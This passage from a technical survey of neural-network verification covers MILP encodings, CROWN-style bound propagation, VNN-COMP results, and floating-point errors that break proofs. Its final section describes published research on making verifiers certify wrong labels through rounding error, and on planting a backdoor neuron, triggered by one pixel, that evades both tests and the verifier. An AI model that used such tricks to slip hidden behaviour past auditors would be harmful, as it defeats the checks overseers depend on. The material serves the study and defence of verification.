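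Tight neuron bounds reduce the number of binary variables and also shrink the triangle relaxation of the neurons that remain unstable, so the solver can prove more before it has to branch. MIPVerify starts with interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and solves linear programs for tighter bounds only on neurons whose interval straddles zero. With these bounds, more than 95% of the images for the first network needed no branching.

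Tjeng and colleagues also measured how much the bounds affect verification time. When they replaced each neuron's separate bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean time on the first network rose from 3.52 seconds to 4,598, a factor of about 1,300. Changing the solver had a much smaller effect. When they kept the tight bounds and replaced the commercial solver Gurobi with free ones, the mean time rose about 5 times with Cbc, to 18.9 seconds, and 10 times with GLPK, to 35.8 seconds, although Cbc also ran out of time on about 0.5% of the images and GLPK on about 4%. Later work on verifiers focused mainly on computing good bounds quickly, and eventually verifiers no longer needed the MILP solver for most queries.

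### Linear bounds without a solver

CROWN, a method by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds the output of a network with no search and no linear program. For an unstable neuron whose sum z lies between l and u, it uses two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The line on the right is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The line on the left passes through the origin and never rises above the ReLU, since α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

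Let f be the right label's score minus a wrong label's score. The verifier has to prove that f is positive throughout the perturbation set. The score difference f is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. Both replacements can only reduce f or leave it unchanged. The result is a weighted sum of the z values, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN can repeat the step until it reaches the pixels. This gives a linear function of the image:

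f(x) ≥ v·x + c, for every x in the perturbation set

If each pixel value may change by at most ε from the original image x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is v·x₀ + c − ε(|v₁| + |v₂| + …). If this value is positive, the network is robust for that image and that wrong label. CROWN computes the bounds l and u for each hidden neuron by running the same procedure backwards from that neuron.

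CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. It also works for curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, because those curves can be enclosed between two straight lines. A MILP can only approximate these functions.

### Tuning the slopes

CROWN sets each slope α by a quick rule. Later versions, known as α-CROWN, adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Beta-CROWN*, 2021).

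A small network shows how much this can matter. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.25

The second neuron is always on, so f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.25 = |x| + 0.25, which is never below 0.25. CROWN replaces ReLU(x) with the lower bound α·x, which gives f(x) ≥ (2α − 1)x + 0.25. The smallest value of that line on [−1, 1] is 0.25 − |2α − 1|. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is −0.75, which is too low to prove that f is positive. With α = 0.5 it is 0.25, the true minimum.

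In general, if g(α) is the bound that CROWN computes from a given set of slopes, then

minimum of f ≥ g(α), for every α from 0 to 1

Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, but all the slopes it tries give valid bounds. In the example, it can stop as soon as α is between 0.375 and 0.625, because the bound is then positive. Stopping earlier leaves the query undecided but can't produce a false proof.

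### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Choosing better slopes can tighten the bound only up to a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the same limit applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of its own sum z. None of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron, with l and u computed as tightly as these linear programs allow. Salman and colleagues also proved that the limit applies to verifiers that work on the dual problem, which looks for multipliers on the constraints instead of values for the neurons.

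They then computed the limit for real networks, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table below gives the results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to prove robust, including those that do have an adversarial example.

| Training | ε | Adversarial example found | No proof: MILP, one hour | No proof: best triangle relaxation | No proof: quick relaxation |
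|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best possible triangle relaxation certified about 10% more of the test images than a quick method did. It still failed to certify another 27% that the MILP solver proved robust, and a better algorithm for solving the same relaxation could not have closed that gap.

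For the certified network the gap was less than 3%. It had been trained to minimise a bound from the same kind of relaxation, which pushes the network towards weights for which the relaxation is accurate. Salman and colleagues point out that the limit may therefore matter little to someone who can choose how to train the network. It matters much more to someone who has to verify an existing network.

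### Case splits as multipliers

One way past the limit is to split an unstable neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, as MILP solvers do. CROWN cannot directly use the condition that defines a case, such as z ≥ 0 for "on". Wang and colleagues give an example with two inputs x and y between −1 and 1. CROWN can bound x + y between −2 and 2, but it has to ignore an earlier split's requirement that x − y ≥ 0.

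Their method, β-CROWN, adds the condition to the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that sets how heavily the condition counts. For the case z ≥ 0,

minimum of f where z ≥ 0 ≥ minimum of (f − β·z) over the whole perturbation set

The inequality holds because β·z is never negative when z ≥ 0, so subtracting it cannot raise f for inputs in this case. Extending the minimum to inputs outside the case cannot raise the minimum either. For the case z < 0, the method adds β·z instead. CROWN then bounds the right-hand side as before, and gradient ascent tunes β together with α.

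In the small example, suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron. In the "on" case, f(x) = x + 0.25, but CROWN still includes x = −1, which is outside this case, and returns a lower bound of −0.75. With the multiplier, the expression becomes (1 − β)x + 0.25. At β = 0.8 its minimum is 0.05, which proves the claim for this case, and at β = 1 it is 0.25, the exact minimum. The "off" case works the same way. With a single input, the verifier could have cut the interval at zero instead. But in an image classifier, a hidden neuron's sum depends on hundreds of pixels, and separate ranges for each pixel can't express the condition that the sum is positive.

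As with α, any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any step. The multipliers are also needed for completeness. Some combinations of splits are contradictory, so no input satisfies them. Plain bound propagation often fails to detect this and leaves the case unresolved. With multipliers, the bound for a contradictory case can rise without limit, and the verifier rules out the case once the bound becomes positive.

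### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any solution that matters. Cuts can link several neurons, including the 0-or-1 variables that record whether they are on. If a cut has the form q ≤ d, where q is a weighted sum of such variables, it can enter the bound through another multiplier γ ≥ 0:

minimum of f subject to the cut ≥ minimum of (f + γ(q − d)) without it

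Wherever the cut holds, q − d is at most 0, so the added term cannot raise f. As before, this makes every γ ≥ 0 valid.

Kaulen and colleagues list two methods of this kind, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, among the components of α,β-CROWN. BICCOS derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. If the verifier has proved that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 7 both on, then any counterexample must satisfy a₃ + a₇ ≤ 1, where a₃ and a₇ are the neurons' 0-or-1 variables. The verifier can use this cut in the other branches of its search, much as a SAT solver reuses a learned clause. Some real inputs may violate the cut, but the verifier has already shown that they are safe.

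### Why GPUs favoured bound propagation

A relaxation on its own is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound restores completeness, but its worst-case running time is exponential. This is true of both MILP solvers and β-CROWN, which differ in how fast they process cases.

A MILP solver solves a linear program for each case. On the digit network with 500 ReLUs, about 16% of MIPVerify's queries used the full 1,200 seconds, and no search reached 30,000 cases, a rate of roughly 25 per second over that time. The usual algorithms for linear programs are hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Bound propagation, by contrast, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform best, and a program can process a large batch of cases at once.

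Each bound from a few steps of gradient ascent may be looser than the exact solution of the linear program, so the verifier may have to split more often, but it computes each bound quickly enough to do so. The bounds aren't always looser, because a typical linear program keeps every hidden neuron's l and u fixed, whereas β-CROWN can tune them along with the final bound. On a standard set of CIFAR-10 queries, Wang and colleagues found that branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs.

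The order of the splits still matters. BaBSR uses a fast relaxation to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds that result from each split, and chooses the best.

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose each split by looking two splits ahead. This takes a lot of computation, so they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice duplicates the most work. They also favour splits that make both halves easier to solve. In one version, a split that makes *a* neurons stable in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Five in each half scores 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other scores only 0.8, because the second half would remain almost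 as hard as the original problem.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead branching gave average speed-ups of 15% to 24% over FSB on six sets of image queries. It solved only two more of the queries that needed branch and bound (413, compared with 411), so the better branching mainly saved time on queries that FSB could already solve.

### Tighter relaxations and what they cost

Like splitting, a tighter relaxation can get past the limit that Salman and colleagues found. The triangle relaxation treats z as a single number between l and u, without accounting for how the neuron's inputs produced it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but relates the neuron's output directly to its inputs.

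In the two-neuron network from the first section, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output, ReLU(x1 + x2), is at most x2 + 1, and the second's, ReLU(x1 − x2), is at most 1 − x2. Summing these bounds gives 2, the true maximum, without any splitting. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, so a verifier adds them only as needed. The paper's fast version outperformed the best possible method based on triangles.

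Multi-neuron relaxations go further and bound several neurons jointly, with constraints of the form

c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … − (k₁z₁ + k₂z₂ + …) ≤ d

Constraints that cover several neurons at once can capture the fact that two neurons never reach their maximum together. According to Shmuel and Katz, existing methods either compute such constraints for every neuron, solve MILPs to find them, or can start only after the verifier has begun branching. Their method computes them for a small selection of neurons and uses single-neuron bounds for the rest. It selects neurons using verifiers' branching rules, which identify where the single-neuron bounds are weakest. They added the method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and tested it on digit classifiers. It solved 49% more queries than standard Marabou and took 17% less time.

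Semidefinite relaxations start from a different description of the ReLU. The output h equals max(0, z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition multiplies unknowns, which a linear program cannot do. A semidefinite program replaces each product of two variables with a new unknown and arranges these unknowns in a matrix Z. It then requires that vᵀZv be at least 0 for every vector v, which is true of any matrix of actual products. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons, the relaxation captures some of the connections between them. But the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues found that β-CROWN, stopped early, proved more images robust than a semidefinite verifier did, in about a thousandth of the time.

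*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a tighter version called the doubly non-negative relaxation. Because h and h − z are never negative, neither are their products, so this relaxation requires every entry of the matrix to be at least 0. On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the paper's method matched the exact MILP answer in 95% of queries.

The standard algorithm for this relaxation ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons. To save memory, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues write the matrix as the product of a much smaller matrix and its transpose. This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one, which is not a valid lower bound and could "prove" a false property. Unlike α- and β-CROWN, which give a valid bound wherever they stop, this method needs a separate certificate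 that the minimum is global. The certificate search never accepted a wrong answer in the experiments, but the researchers ran it by solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not yet scale.

### Where MILP is still in use

MILP remains useful on small networks and as a last step after faster methods have tightened the bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN. MIPVerify also tightened bounds before solving the MILP, but α,β-CROWN computes them on a GPU.

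BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), analyses the perturbation sets of several images together. It uses one MILP to bound neurons in the early layers and another to verify the whole batch in the later layers. A third MILP checks individual images that may not be robust.

Researchers are still improving the encoding. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some unstable neurons in the last hidden layer need no binary variable. If the solver is minimising f, and a neuron with input z has an output h with a positive weight in f, then minimising f makes h as small as the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z allow, which is exactly max(0, z). Only neurons with negative weights need a binary variable, because minimising f pushes their outputs up. If half the weights are negative, this halves the number of binary variables in that layer.

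The shortcut does not work in earlier layers, where raising a neuron's output may raise one later neuron's output and lower another's. Xu and colleagues prove that no encoding can use fewer binary variables in these layers unless P = NP. Their verifier works around this by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last, to compute tight bounds for the next one. Without this step, the new encoding reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP.

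## The annual verification competition: what can be proved and at what size

The neural network verifier α,β-CROWN won the main track of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in July 2026, as it had in 2025. It settled 94% of the 3,373 queries, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020, and it gives the broadest available picture of what verifiers can handle. Besides image classifiers and ACAS Xu, the tasks cover networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, detect malware, look up database records and predict power flows in an electricity grid.

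### The rules

The rules were nearly the same in 2025 and 2026. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one of two GPU machines with fewer cores. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with 32 cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

A benchmark is a set of related queries. Its proposer sets a time limit for each query, and these limits can total at most six hours, though the organisers allowed a few exceptions in 2026. A set of 200 image queries, for example, has a limit of 100 seconds per query.

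A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Faster answers earn no extra points. On each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, and a tool's final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Without the rescaling, one benchmark of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers would have made up almost a third of the 2026 result.

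The organisers don't know most of the right answers, so they accept an answer of "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Under these rules, a tool that always answered "proved" would gain points on average if other tools refuted fewer than one in 16 of its answers. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and may report a property as proved when the sampled range contains no violation. In 2025 it reported 1,122 such "proofs" in the main track, more than the 1,074 from PyRAT, which computes sound bounds.

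The teams vote on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half the teams form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Tool | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Proved | Refuted | 2025 score (of 1,600) | Proved | Refuted |
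|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | – | – | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | – | – | – |

The 2025 scores come from a strict check of counterexamples. Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so the organisers also published scores with a small tolerance. With that tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points.

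Like α,β-CROWN, the other leading tools combine bounds with case splits. NeuralSAT adds the conflict-driven learning of SAT solvers. PyRAT propagates zonotopes, which are shapes that represent how different neurons depend on the same inputs. It then splits either inputs or neurons.

Vibecheck took second place with 97% of the winner's score. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, MILP solving and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver.

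SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that the organisers can use as a baseline. It runs a standard attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the query. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which it solved nothing, but the results fit the pattern that simple attacks find most known counterexamples, while difficult proofs need a search.

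The scores are a poor measure of progress from one year to the next, because the benchmarks and many of the individual queries change. The organisers have proposed a fixed set of benchmarks for tracking progress in future competitions.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty

The table below compares some of the 2025 benchmarks from both tracks. The last column gives the number of queries α,β-CROWN proved or refuted.

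| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
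| ReluSplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 171 of 220 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG16, the largest network, but only 62.5% of those about the vision transformers, which have about 2,000 times fewer parameters.

VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. The competition set 18 properties for it, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of them and refuted one, and the next best tool, nnenum, settled 15. A change to one pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, because each neuron there sees only a patch of three by three pixels. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most neurons stay on or stay off. About 124 million of the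 parameters belong to the last three layers, which contain only 8,192 ReLUs. These parameters make the matrix multiplications larger but add few neurons that a verifier might have to split.

Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and vision transformers apply the same design to images. The benchmark has two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, one with two layers and the other with three, with three attention heads per layer (the parts that let the network combine information from different regions of the image). The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept the networks this small because transformers are so hard to verify. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, while batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it is linear.

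The transformer queries test whether changing the pixels by at most 1/255 each can alter the label. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties and refuted none. PyRAT proved 83, and NeuralSAT proved 67. The two networks correctly label only 60% and 62% of unaltered test images.

Several other features matter more than the number of parameters. The number of unstable neurons is one of them, and ReluSplitter increases it on purpose. One way to do so is to replace a neuron that is always on, with output z, by the expression

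z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

This holds for every number c. If c lies between the lower and upper bounds of z, both new neurons are unstable. α,β-CROWN left 49 of the 220 ReluSplitter queries unsettled. That number doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting, because the benchmark also contains the original networks, and some of those were already hard.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the dimension of the perturbation set. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, so verifiers can split the input region directly, as with ACAS Xu. Five of the seven tools settled all 32 queries.

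Even a large network can be easy to verify when the perturbation set is small. The MetaRoom specifications cover tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99% of these queries, but the proofs cover movements far smaller than a robot would make.

Bounds get looser with depth because each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's, so errors build up. Products of variables cause a separate problem, especially in transformers, where attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Unlike a ReLU, a product of two varying numbers stays curved however often the verifier splits their ranges, so each split reduces the error without removing it.

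### Training a network so that it is easy to verify

Developers can train networks that are easier to verify instead of waiting for better verifiers. Certified training aims to do this by minimising a bound on the worst-case error. Many current methods use interval bounds because they are fast enough to compute at every training step.

Suppose a neuron computes 3x1 − 3x2 and each input may vary by 0.1 in either direction. The neuron's sum may vary by 3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 in either direction. With weights of 1 and −1, it could vary by only 0.2. Training on interval bounds therefore favours smaller weights and sums that stay on one side of zero, so fewer neurons are unstable. This training also restricts what the network can learn, so accuracy falls.

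MTL-IBP, a recent method, balances the two aims with a weighted loss:

loss = (1 − λ)·(loss on attacked images) + λ·(loss computed from interval bounds)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with λ = 1 the network trains on interval bounds alone. Values in between give higher accuracy than λ = 1 but make the network harder to verify.

A new 2026 benchmark uses six networks trained with this method. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

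| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

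At 8/255, these networks are about twice as accurate as the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. But ordinary training has produced CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 95% accuracy since the mid-2010s, so networks with a guarantee at 2/255 are roughly 10 percentage points less accurate, and those with a guarantee at 8/255 are at least 37 points less accurate. Architecture may explain some of this gap, since the best ordinary classifiers are often larger. With the standard network, moving from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 points and certified accuracy by 31.

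The larger perturbation set also led to fewer timeouts, although a larger ε makes any given network harder to verify. The networks differ, and training for 8/255 probably pushes the weights more strongly toward tight bounds, which makes the resulting network easier to verify.

The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. It might still be the more robust of the two. If the verifier could prove robustness for every unanswered query, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Its certified accuracy may therefore be limited by the verifier rather than by the network itself. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, after almost 35 days of computing in total.

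### How filtering and tuning affect the results

Most proposers choose queries that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so the share a tool settles in the competition differs from the share it would settle on ordinary data. In the certified-training benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the queries on the full test sets. The proposer sorted those queries by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and chose 60 for the competition, including 18 on which it had timed out. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%. Vibecheck settled 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

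For the vision transformers, the proposers removed every image for which a strong attack found an adversarial example and every image that a method like CROWN could easily verify, so the 62.5% success rate applies only to the remaining images. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that CROWN could verify but kept some with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to catch tools that wrongly report proofs. Partly because of this filter, SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and α-CROWN, proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties in 2026. It refuted 33, as many as the winner.

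For VGG16, by contrast, the benchmark's proposer chose images and pixels at random, and some queries allow changes to very few pixels. A perfect score on 18 such queries is weak evidence that verifiers can handle VGG16 when the whole image can change.

Tuning makes tools look stronger than they would be for a typical user. The teams choose their own settings, sometimes separately for each benchmark. They choose them before the organisers publish the final queries, but they already know the networks and the type of question. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no such tuning. The organisers listed reducing tuning as a goal after both competitions. One reason for entering SuperSimple was to show what non-experts can achieve without a specialised setup, and it settled 46% of the regular queries in 2026.

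### The distance to frontier models

The leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, but some open models give an idea of the scale. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers, which are the image benchmarks most similar to language models.

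The gap in input size is similar. Kimi K2 could initially read about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and represents each as 7,168 numbers, or more than 900 million numbers in total. VGG16 has about 6,000 times fewer input values, and the vision transformers have about 300,000 times fewer. One 2025 benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, had 1.2 million input values, but the tools that solved it found counterexamples to all six properties, so they proved none of them.

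## Proofs that failed on real hardware

The verification proofs in the previous sections are about functions on the real numbers. A deployed network only approximates such a function, because computers have limited precision and round the result of almost every operation. Most verifiers round as well. Rounding in either the network or the verifier, or an ordinary programming bug, can lead to a proof that does not hold for the running program.

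### How the order of addition changes a sum

Most networks use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, which is enough to store 16,777,216 exactly but not 16,777,217, which rounds to 16,777,216. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 therefore depends on the order of addition:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0
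- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

If a network picks one label when this sum is above 0.5 and another when it is below, the order of addition determines the label. The differences are much smaller with everyday numbers. For example, in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ by about 10^−16. An error this small matters only when two scores are almost tied, although later layers can magnify it.

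A network's definition does not specify the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and the grouping depends on the chip and the software library. Some libraries also use different formulas, such as Winograd convolution, which computes a convolutional layer faster but with larger rounding errors.

MILP solvers also add tolerances, typically treating a switch as 0 if its value is within about 0.00001 of 0. In the big-M constraint h ≤ u·a with u = 1,000, a switch at a = 0.00001 lets a neuron that is supposedly off output 0.01. This slack mostly produces false counterexamples, which the user can detect by running the network on them. A rounding error can also make the solver discard a case that contains a real counterexample, and the resulting false proof is harder to detect.

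### Inputs that flip a certified label

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs by MIPVerify, the MILP verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. They trained small convolutional classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took 32 images from each dataset that MIPVerify had certified as robust. For each image they followed three steps:

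1. They dimmed the image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Reducing the brightness factor by less than another 0.0000001 would have made certification fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the altered image, within the permitted pixel changes, on which the original label had the smallest lead over its rivals. This lead was close to zero.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels of that image, staying within the permitted range, and kept the changes that reduced the lead when the actual program ran the network.

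They repeated the search with each of five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each dataset led to a wrong label despite the certificate.

| Convolution method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
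| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search found false certificates in 82 of 320 cases, so someone who can choose the inputs can make MIPVerify issue them. This rate does not apply to MIPVerify's certificates in general, because Jia and Rinard had deliberately dimmed the images to the edge of what it could certify.

Looser verifiers have some accidental protection against rounding error. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN wrongly certified. The network's last ReLU receives a sum whose maximum over the perturbation set is exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic the neuron never turns on. The competing label has a fixed score of 0.0000001, so a rounding error larger than that flips the decision. Jia and Rinard found inputs that flipped the network's label under all five convolution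 methods.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who designs the network can also make the rounding error much larger. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around a neuron that computes

ReLU(ω·b − ω + 1)

Here b is the output of an earlier neuron and lies between 0 and 1, and ω is at least 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion. When b = 1, the correct result is 1, which the deployed network gets because it adds the 1 last. The solver chooses its own order of operations, and if it adds the 1 to ω first, rounding removes the 1. The neuron then appears to output 0 for every input, and the whole input range appears to have the same label.

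Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 versions of this network using MIPVerify with the Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK solvers. They checked whether any permitted input gets a different label from the input 0.75. Such an input exists for every version, but all three solvers reported each time that there was none.

A weight of 18 quadrillion (2^54) is easy to notice, so they also spread it over many layers as a product of smaller weights. The weights average about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2.1 with 50. These disguised networks misled MIPVerify in every test with ω above 2^54. At 2^54, more than 92% of them misled it with all three solvers.

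The neuron can also serve as a backdoor in an ordinary classifier. Zombori and colleagues added one to a digit classifier and set it to activate when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so tests on those images would not trigger the backdoor, and the verifier did not detect it either. As a defence, they propose making very small changes to the weights before verification, which would stop the two large numbers from cancelling exactly. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

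A verifier with exact arithmetic would find this backdoor, but an attacker could instead make the network harmless when the neuron outputs 1 and harmful when it outputs 0. An exact verifier would then correctly prove that the real-number function is harmless, while a program that adds the 1 to ω first would behave harmfully. Since the order of addition can vary between machines, the network could pass an auditor's tests on one machine and misbehave on another.

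### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Hardware differences also affected the 2025 verification competition, where no one was trying to cause them. Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so the organisers published a second set of results in which they also accepted counterexamples within a millionth of violating the property. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that this tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking.

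It had a much larger effect on the number of incorrect results that Kaulen and colleagues report:

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The total number of errors rose from 62 to 495. Each tool's increase equals the drop in its accepted proofs, which suggests that the tolerance made more counterexamples valid and that these overturned other tools' proofs. SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433 additional errors. It finished last and is unsound by design because it relies on sampling. Without SobolBox, the total rose from 7 to 58.

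Some of the overturned proofs may have been correct, because a tolerance can make an input count as a counterexample even when it doesn't violate the property. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the maximum of y is exactly 2, so y always stays below 2.0000005. With a tolerance of a millionth, the input (1, 0) would still count as a counterexample, because its output of 2 is within a millionth of the limit.

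To address this problem, the 2026 rules let a counterexample overturn a proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance in a fixed software environment on a CPU, according to Ladner and colleagues. A counterexample that comes within 0.0001 of violating the output condition still earns full points but does not count against other tools. The reference program also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the organisers' choice of software version.

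Under these rules, Agate had 955 incorrect results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of these results are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of the tool's poor performance to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples.

### Hidden counterexamples as a test

The competition cannot detect a false proof when no tool can refute the property. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver.

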